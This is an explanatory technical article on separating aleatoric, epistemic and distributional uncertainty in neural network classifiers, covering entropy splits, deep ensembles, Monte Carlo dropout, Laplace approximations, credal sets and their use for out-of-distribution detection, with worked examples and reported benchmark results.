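# Separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs

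## Three sources of uncertainty and the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far to trust each prediction. Much of the work concerns neural network classifiers, for which a single uncertainty score is often not enough. A prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous, because the training data left the network's parameters loosely determined, or because the input is very different from the training data. The last case is the subject of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID).

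Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits is given a clear 7, a smudge halfway between a 1 and a 7, and a picture of a shoe. The 7 is easy to classify. The smudge is a digit, but no reader could tell which one. The shoe is not a digit, but the network will still return a probability for each of the ten digits because it has no other kind of output.

### From image to probabilities

Most of the network's layers serve to turn the image into a vector of numbers, its features. A last layer converts the features into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

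$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change them. The largest probability is the network's confidence.

Entropy puts a number on how widely the probabilities spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the network puts 0.99 on "7" and 0.01 on "1" for the clear digit, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. An even split between "1" and "7" for the smudge gives exactly 1 bit. The maximum for ten classes is about 3.3 bits, which occurs when each class gets 0.1.

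Entropy measures only the spread of a distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of two coins, one known to be fair and the other with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Averaging over the possible biases gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so the entropy is the same, even though the observer knows the first coin's bias exactly and knows nothing about the second's.

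Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the shoe gets close to 3.3 bits, as one might hope, because it only rewards the network for putting probability on the right label of a training image, and none of the training images show shoes. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs and receives a bird. The bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, but the softmax registers only relative fit, so most of the probability tends to go to "cat".

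*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The logit of class $k$ is then $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the slopes for that class. The gap between the logit with the steepest slope in that direction and the others grows without limit, and the softmax exponentiates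 this gap, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes share the same slopes in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a popular correction for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same confidence.

The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not settle what happens to the shoe. Hein and colleagues still tried the construction on uniform noise images. For their digit network, scaling the images up by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that this rules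 out arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data.

The same digit network did better on real pictures of clothing than the theorem might suggest. Its average confidence was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of shirts, bags and shoes. The second figure is well above the 0.1 that a uniform prediction over the ten classes would give, but a detector can still use the gap between the two averages.

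### Ambiguity, ignorance and unfamiliarity

Aleatoric uncertainty, also called data uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. It remains even for someone who knows the true label probabilities. If a thousand people labelled a smudged digit, perhaps half would write 1 and half 7, and a perfect model could do no better than predict a 50% chance of each.

Epistemic uncertainty, also called model uncertainty, comes from not knowing the true label probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may consider both answers equally likely in each case, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In digit classification, epistemic uncertainty would arise for a perfectly legible 7 written in a style that appears only twice in the training set, because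 two examples are too little evidence to determine the network's answer.

Distributional uncertainty arises because the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is the shoe.

Researchers usually distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define epistemic uncertainty as the kind "which can be explained away given enough data", and Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise call it the reducible part of the total. Kendall and Gal tested this on networks that estimate the distance of each pixel in a photograph. When they trained on a quarter, a half and the whole of one dataset, their epistemic measure fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric one stayed near 0.5. When they gave the network trained on the whole dataset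 indoor photographs from another dataset, the epistemic measure rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric one did not rise.

Kendall and Gal, whose work made the distinction popular in deep learning, conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. Their second experiment fits this conclusion less well. The networks labelled the pixels of road scenes, and indoor photographs again served as the unfamiliar test. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, so the two estimates were not fully separate.

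The definition by reducibility is also disputed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who use it, concede that it looks "somewhat blurry upon closer inspection", because what counts as reducible depends on what one may add. More training images of smudges will not help, but a second measurement might. For example, a digital pen that records the direction of each stroke could separate the 1s from the 7s. This would remove noise that had counted as irreducible, so aleatoric uncertainty would fall, but epistemic uncertainty would rise because the new setting would need more data to learn. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split is a modeling convention and not a property of the data. It makes sense only once the inputs, the labels and the class of models are fixed.

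### Two sources or three

Uncertainty about the shoe can be classed as epistemic, because the training set had no shoes and adding labelled ones would remove the uncertainty. Gawlikowski and colleagues class it this way in their general scheme, where model uncertainty covers any lack of knowledge, whether the input is inside or outside the network's domain. They note, however, that methods built for OOD detection often use a separate term for unfamiliarity.

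That separate term comes from Malinin and Gales (2018), whose *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* proposed a kind of network designed to express it. They call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", because the model can confidently identify an input as hard to classify. Distributional uncertainty is an "unknown-unknown", because the input is unlike the model's training data and the model has no basis for a confident prediction of any kind. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that Bayesian methods, which keep a distribution over possible parameters, treat this mismatch as part of model uncertainty, but count it separately themselves.

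There is a decent argument for treating unfamiliar inputs as a third source of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the true label probabilities, and when a digit classifier is shown a shoe, it's unclear that any exist. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the probability of a label given an input is $p(x,y)/p(x)$, which is undefined if the training distribution never produces that input, because $p(x)$ is then zero. Collecting more digits would not determine the probability that a shoe is a 7. Someone would have to change the distribution, and perhaps add a class for "not a digit". Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise a similar worry about coin tosses, which let an observer estimate the coin's bias and the remaining uncertainty about it only if nobody swaps the coin.

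The question is still live. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, asked for a "domain" term beside the aleatoric and epistemic ones. Their proposal is to model the joint distribution of inputs and labels given the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which factors as

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

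The first factor measures how plausible $x$ is as an input, and the second is the usual prediction. A classifier normally supplies only the second, and on this view, no way of splitting up the prediction's uncertainty can make up for the missing first factor. This is a position paper, so the claim rests on argument and on earlier findings that the split works poorly in practice.

### Detection as ranking

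An OOD detector gives each input a score, with higher here meaning less familiar, and flags inputs that score above a threshold the user picks. The standard baseline, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), uses the maximum softmax probability and treats low-confidence inputs as suspect. Entropy can also serve as the score. OOD detection has also become the common proxy for the quality of an epistemic uncertainty estimate, because an input from a never-seen distribution is the textbook case of ignorance (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*). That use assumes that unfamiliarity belongs under epistemic uncertainty.

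The difficulty of the task depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the training data (near-OOD) or hardly resemble it at all (far-OOD). For a model trained to read digits, handwritten letters are near-OOD and images of shoes are far-OOD. Hofman and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the training set. Their near-OOD inputs come from the image collections SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far-OOD inputs come from iNaturalist and Textures.

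The usual measure of success is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random ID input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. Suppose a detector uses entropy as its score and a test set holds six images:

| Image | Group | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
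| clear 7 | ID | 0.1 |
| clear 3 | ID | 0.2 |
| smudge | ID | 1.0 |
| shoe | OOD | 0.5 |
| shirt | OOD | 1.4 |
| bag | OOD | 2.1 |

Three OOD images and three ID images make nine pairs. The shirt and the bag rank above all three digits, which puts six pairs in the right order. The shoe ranks above the two clear digits but below the smudged one, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Without the smudged digit in the test set, it would be 1.

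AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to choose one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. With only three digits in the table, the nearest equivalent is to let all three pass. That requires a threshold of 1.0 or just above, which also lets the shoe pass, so the rate is one in three. This convention treats ID as the positive class. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but generally alters the false-positive rate, so readers should check which convention a table uses.

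The false-positive rate often reveals problems that the AUROC hides. With confidence as the score, the digit network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.972 on images of clothing, with a false-positive rate of 12.1%. On handwritten letters, the AUROC was still fairly high at 0.883, but the detector accepted 37.4% of the letters as digits. On noise images tuned to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC was 0.031, which means that in nearly every pair of a digit and a noise image, the noise image received the higher confidence.

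### Telling the smudge from the shoe

The AUROC of 0.972 on clothing overstates how well plain confidence detects far-OOD inputs, because the ID images were ordinary digits, few of them ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues built a harder version, Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the clean ones and treats both as in-distribution. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the benchmark's ambiguous digits are made: a network that compresses images into short codes encodes two real digits, and the blended codes are decoded into a new image. With Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set, the clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing correspond to the clear 7, the smudge and the shoe.

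Mukhoti and colleagues tested softmax entropy on clean digits, ambiguous digits and out-of-distribution (OOD) images of clothing. Entropy separated the clean digits from the ambiguous ones, as it should, but the clothing's entropy values were spread over the same range as the digits', so no threshold could separate clothing from digits. They also found that one network could give an OOD image low entropy while another trained on the same data gave it high entropy. They note that standard benchmarks with little label noise often fail to reveal the problem.

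Even if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both lead to a warning, the distinction matters when a system can decline to answer or gather more information, because the source of the uncertainty then determines what it should do next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that real systems often have these options. They accept the old Bayesian argument that someone who must choose a label immediately should choose the most probable one, whatever the source of the doubt.

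The system should accept that the smudge is ambiguous. Its probabilities are sound, and "1 or 7, about even" is a useful report that a postal sorter could check against the rest of the address. Asking for more labelled smudges would waste the labelling budget. For the shoe, the probabilities are unreliable, even when one of them is high. The system should discard them and pass the image to a person or, if shoes are going to keep turning up, collect examples and retrain, as Malinin and Gales recommend for distributional uncertainty. A detector that confuses the two cases will reject sound predictions for ambiguous digits and accept confident but meaningless predictions for shoes.

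## Splitting uncertainty by comparing several models

A single network can return nearly the same probabilities for a smudged digit as for a shoe. Comparing several networks trained on the same digits can help tell these cases apart. If each network splits its probability evenly between 1 and 7, the uncertainty probably comes from the image. If one assigns nearly all its probability to 1 and another assigns as much to 7, the training data evidently didn't determine the answer.

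### Average entropy plus disagreement

Suppose $M$ models classify the same input, and model $m$ returns the probabilities $p^{(m)}$. The combined prediction is their average:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

Its entropy $H(\bar p)$ is the predictive entropy, the usual measure of total uncertainty. To split it, subtract the average entropy of the individual models:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)}) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p^{(m)}_k \log p^{(m)}_k$$

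The $\bar p_k$ in front of the first logarithm is itself an average over the models. Writing it out as one lets the two logarithms merge:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p^{(m)}_k \log \frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}$$

For each model, the inner sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and the average prediction, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Predictive entropy is therefore the models' average entropy plus their average divergence from the average prediction.

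The average entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Each model gives a single set of label probabilities, so the entropy of its prediction measures only uncertainty about the label. The distance term is the mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If we pick a model at random and draw a label from its prediction, the mutual information is how much we learn, on average, about which model was picked from seeing only the label. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

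Most work on this split uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). Here are three pairs of models for a two-class problem:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top row shows the result the smudge should give, and the middle row shows the result a user hopes to get for the shoe. Both rows have the same predictive entropy. The bottom row could come from a clear 7, but it could also come from a shoe that both networks happen to read as the same digit, because comparing models does not expose a mistake that they share.

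Mutual information also cannot exceed $\log M$, because the most we can learn from a label is which of the $M$ models produced it. With five models the maximum is 1.61 nats for any number of classes, whereas the predictive entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.91 nats.

When the output is a number, such as the distance to an object, variance takes the place of entropy. Each model predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the law of total variance gives

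$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Suppose three networks place an object at 2, 5 and 8 metres, with noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The aleatoric part is the average noise variance, 1. The means differ from their average of 5 by 3, 0 and 3 metres, so the epistemic part is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and the total is 7 square metres. If all three networks had said 5 metres, the epistemic part would be zero, even though they would still disagree about the noise. The variance split registers only disagreement about the mean, while the entropy split registers any difference between the predicted distributions.

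### Where the models come from

In Bayesian theory, the models come from the posterior, which weights every possible setting of a network's parameters by how well it explains the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. Each setting gives its own label probabilities for an input, so the posterior produces a distribution over label distributions, called a second-order distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so practitioners use a handful of models obtained by methods that need less computation.

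Deep ensembles are the simplest of these. The user trains the same architecture on the same data several times and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. All of the disagreement between members therefore comes from randomness in training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found this randomness to be a larger source of epistemic uncertainty than the choice of training examples. Ten members require ten training runs and ten passes for every prediction, so ensembles usually have only five to ten members, a coarse sample of the possible models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn that such small samples will systematically miss less likely predictions, and that this degrades the epistemic estimate most.

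Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on after training and passes the same input through the network many times, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The extra computation therefore happens during prediction instead of training. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) used 30 passes per image to grade photographs of the retina. The method requires a network trained with dropout, which rules out many large language models.

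The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian distribution and sets the width from the curvature of the training loss. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights tightly there, and wide where the loss is flat, because different weights would fit the data almost as well. Sampling weights from this Gaussian gives the models to compare. The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so users must approximate it, which requires the training data. The sampled models also all stay near one solution, whereas separately trained networks may end up far apart.

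All three methods rely on the models disagreeing more away from the training data than on it. Every member of a deep ensemble is trained to fit the same labelled digits, which makes their predictions more alike on similar inputs. The loss does not constrain their predictions on shoes, so members with different starting weights can disagree there.

This is expected but not guaranteed. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give the example of a linear classifier. It cannot have high epistemic uncertainty about an input far from its decision boundary, even if the input is also far from all the training points, because all the plausible boundaries leave that input on the same side.

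### When plain entropy detects better

Mutual information looks like the obvious score for an OOD detector, since it is zero for the smudge. On clean benchmarks, though, plain predictive entropy often beats it. A small example shows how this can happen. Two models give probabilities for "7" and "1", and the scores are in nats:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
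|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear 7 | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| smudge | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0 |
| shoe | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.647 | 0.006 |

Mutual information correctly ranks the shoe above the smudge but wrongly ranks it below the clear 7. This is because the two models spread their probability in similar ways on the shoe, while one happens to be less confident than the other on the 7. Predictive entropy correctly ranks the shoe well above the 7 but wrongly ranks it below the smudge. If nearly all the ID images in a benchmark are clear, most of the comparisons that determine the AUROC are like the one between the shoe and the 7, so entropy has the higher AUROC. A test set with many ambiguous digits, such as Dirty-MNIST, improves mutual information's AUROC relative to entropy's.

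Ensemble members make uncertain predictions on some unfamiliar inputs. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on random polygons. In the deep ensemble, the members' average entropy rose along with the mutual information. A detector can use that rise in average entropy, even though it is labeled aleatoric uncertainty, but a detector that scores by mutual information alone ignores it. Mutual information is also subject to sampling error, because it is often close to zero and five or ten members give only a rough estimate of it.

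### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer and colleagues dispute that these are the right quantities. They list properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, and check the entropy split against this list. With two classes, a prediction is the probability $\theta$ of the positive class, and a second-order distribution spreads belief over values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. They measure uncertainty in bits, so its maximum is 1.

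Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for someone who knows nothing. A uniform distribution over $\theta$ usually represents this state, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for someone who is certain that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 and considers both equally likely, even though that person knows the outcome is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. This matters for OOD detection because if the models all give similarly uncertain predictions for a shoe, mutual information is low despite the lack of knowledge.

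They also argue that epistemic uncertainty should not change when belief moves along the scale without changing width. They compare a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85 and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since the integral gives about 0.043. The objection still holds, because moving the interval to the edge of the scale, from 0.6 to 1, raises mutual information to 0.068 bits even though the width is still 0.4.

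Wimmer and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that mutual information can fall when belief becomes more spread out around the same average. Spreading belief this way leaves the average prediction unchanged, so the predictive entropy stays the same. The average entropy cannot rise, because entropy is a concave function. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy, so it cannot fall. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the property. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), who all co-wrote the original critique, state the correct result for a family of measures that includes mutual information in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Later papers, including those by Toure and Stephens and by Grünefeld and colleagues, still repeat the incorrect claim.

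Wimmer and colleagues have a more basic objection to adding the parts up, which is that true aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, while the average entropy is an estimate that depends on what the models have learned. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum and the parts must add up, the aleatoric part has to be zero, even for a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that subtracting an ideal epistemic measure from the total would give, at best, a lower bound on the true noise. The entropy split avoids this contradiction only because mutual information is not at its maximum under a uniform belief, which was their first objection.

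Their experiments used deep ensembles and Laplace approximations with ten models each. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate should have approached a constant, because the images were no noisier. In three of four cases it started high and fell. The epistemic estimate was mostly low even when the models were trained on little data and performed poorly. In another test, they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels. In most cases the epistemic estimate barely changed while accuracy fell sharply. They consider this implausible, but it is weaker evidence than the first result, because shrinking an image destroys information and we would expect most of the added uncertainty to be aleatoric.

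The polygon test is the most awkward result for OOD detection. The Laplace approximation attributed almost all of the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while the deep ensemble divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The total from the Laplace approximation was also about five times as high as the ensemble's. Both methods used the same formula, so the split depended on how the models were made.

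### Other measures of disagreement

One reply is to measure disagreement separately for each class, as Sale and colleagues proposed in 2024. For class $k$, let $p_k$ be the probability that a model assigns to it. The label either is class $k$ or it isn't, so the law of total variance applies:

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \mathbb{E}[p_k(1-p_k)] + \mathrm{Var}[p_k]$$

On the right, the expectation over the models serves as the aleatoric part and the variance over the models as the epistemic part. For the two contradictory models in the first table, the total is 0.25, with 0.0099 aleatoric and 0.2401 epistemic. Variance does not change when belief moves along the scale, which answers one of the objections. But complete ignorance still scores lower than conflict, because a uniform belief has a variance of 1/12 and a belief split evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/4. Grünefeld and colleagues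 are therefore too generous when they write that this split avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found.

Toure and Stephens raise a different problem. The variance of $p_k$ can't exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, so for a class with an average probability of 0.01 it stays below 0.01, no matter how much the models disagree. Rare classes therefore barely register. They propose dividing by the average:

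$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

This formula comes from a second-order approximation of the entropy around the average prediction. The second derivative of $-p_k\log p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, so a variance of $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ lowers the average entropy by about $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]/(2\bar p_k)$. Entropy has no terms that mix two classes, so these reductions add up across classes, and their sum approximates the mutual information. The approximation is accurate only when the models differ slightly. For the two contradictory models, the sum is 0.480, while the exact value is 0.637.

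Toure and Stephens tested the sum as an OOD score on two tasks. In the first, they trained models on images of clothing and used handwritten Japanese characters as the OOD set. In the second, they trained models on hospital records of intensive-care patients and used records of newborns as the OOD set.

| Score | Clothing vs characters (AUROC) | Intensive care vs newborns (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
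| Summed variance | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of $C_k$ | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The gain over mutual information is about the size of the variation between runs. With a deep ensemble on the hospital records, it almost vanished (0.753 against 0.752). Both measures of disagreement beat the maximum softmax probability by a wide margin, so the advantage of plain confidence or entropy on clean benchmarks does not hold on all data. The contributions of single classes were weaker detectors than the sum, with AUROCs from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags. They are more useful for showing which classes the models disagree about, for instance whether the doubt about a retinal photograph is between two harmless grades or between a harmless grade and one that needs treatment.

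Toure and Stephens also tested whether the two parts stay separate. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. They then divided the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, so 0 means a clean separation. When they trained every layer of a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ratio for mutual information stayed at or below 0.04. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a Bayesian output layer, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83, so this way of adding uncertainty estimates to an existing model takes less compute but separates the two parts poorly. The choice between mutual information and the sum of $C_k$ mattered much less than which layers were trained.

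Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier take a more general approach and derive the split from a proper loss function, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction matches the true label probabilities. They treat each model in turn as the possible truth. Total uncertainty is then the expected loss of the models' averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss when predicting with knowledge of which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, or how much that knowledge would reduce the expected loss.

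The logarithmic loss leads back to predictive entropy and mutual information. The Brier loss, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, gives the average squared distance between the models and their consensus. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so only disagreement about the most probable class counts. The table compares two models that contradict each other with two that agree on the class but not on how probable it is:

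| Loss | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| Brier | 0.480 | 0.076 |
| Zero-one | 0.490 | 0 |

Hofman and colleagues then compared the three epistemic measures as OOD scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were photographs from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, scenes from Places365 and house numbers from SVHN. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

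| OOD set | Models | Logarithmic | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
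| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information, the logarithmic version and the measure most criticized on theoretical grounds, came first in all nine rows. It led the Brier version by at most 0.013. The zero-one version was well behind, probably because it is zero whenever the models agree on a label, however much their confidence differs. The comparison covers only epistemic measures, so it does not show whether predictive entropy would have done better. Hofman and colleagues add that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift being tested. It does depend on the task, since the zero-one version was the most efficient when they used the same measures to choose which images to label next.

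### Credal sets

Complete ignorance causes trouble partly because it is represented as a probability distribution. A uniform distribution over $\theta$ can mean that someone has no idea what $\theta$ is, or that they know all values are equally common. A credal set avoids this ambiguity by listing the label distributions that remain plausible without assigning them probabilities. The set contains every distribution if someone knows nothing, and only one if they know the coin is fair.

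A common measure of epistemic uncertainty for such a set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest entropy in it:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{Q}) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} H(p) - \min_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} H(p)$$

For two classes and complete ignorance, the entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit, so the measure takes its maximum value, 1, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted. For the fair coin it is 0. But the measure is even more sensitive than mutual information to where the plausible values of $\theta$ lie. The gap is 0.12 bits if they run from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.39 bits if they run from 0.45 to 0.85, an interval of the same width.

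Most methods build the credal set from an ensemble, so they still require training several models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) uses a single trained network instead. The method adds the same constant to one class's logit for every training image, and increases the constant until the likelihood of the training labels falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. It then decreases the constant from zero until the likelihood falls to the same fraction. Adding each of these two limits to the class's logit for a new image gives the highest and lowest plausible probabilities of that class. Repeating this for each class gives a set of intervals, and the credal set contains every distribution that fits inside them.

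In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the ensemble-based methods had slightly higher AUROCs for OOD detection, but some needed ten fully trained models, while decalibration needed no extra training. Decalibration also works on large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images to text and is too expensive for most users to retrain. But the limits on each constant come from the training data and are the same for every new image, so the width of the intervals depends only on that image's logits. If a shoe and a 7 produce the same logits, they get the same credal set, whereas a real ensemble might tell them apart.

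### Disagreement in large networks

Comparing models this way only works if they differ. Andreas Kirsch reported in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks grow larger. He found this in architectures ranging from simple fully connected networks to vision transformers.

His explanation starts with an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. If each member averages the predictions of $n$ networks, the differences between individual networks largely cancel out, and the variance between members falls in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose the probability of a "7" varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 from one network to the next. For averages of nine networks, the standard deviation is 0.1. Under the approximation Toure and Stephens use, mutual information drops from about 0.18 nats to 0.02, even though nothing new has been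 learned about the input, because the training data are the same.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network does something similar internally, acting as an average over many smaller networks. He supported this by extracting varied sub-models from large networks, which recovered some of the missing disagreement. OOD detection can still work after the collapse, since dividing every score by nine leaves the AUROC unchanged. But a threshold chosen for a small network would accept almost every input when applied to a large one, and the AUROC would also fall if disagreement shrank faster on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

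### Language models

Comparing several models is even harder with large language models. Most users cannot train several of them, many were trained without dropout, and the data needed for a Laplace approximation are usually not public. Researchers have mostly tested the remaining methods on questions with one right answer, where any variation in a model's answers is a sign that it may be wrong.

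This convenience disappears when a question is ambiguous, because a well-informed model should spread its probability over all the valid answers, just as a good digit classifier should for the smudge. Tomov and colleagues (2025) found that existing estimators perform close to chance once questions carry non-trivial aleatoric uncertainty. An estimator can therefore score well on an ordinary question-answering benchmark without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

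Grünefeld and colleagues offer a way to estimate both parts from a single unmodified model. Instead of training other models, they ask how much the predicted probability would change if the parameters were slightly different. Let $g$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters $\theta$, which here stand for the network's weights. For small changes, the variance of the prediction is approximately

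$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx g^\top \mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\, g$$

The covariance describes how uncertain each parameter is and how these uncertainties are related. It is too large to compute for a language model, so the method assumes that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent. The epistemic estimate then reduces to the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert g \rVert^2$, up to an unknown constant. The aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$. Computing both estimates takes one forward and one backward pass.

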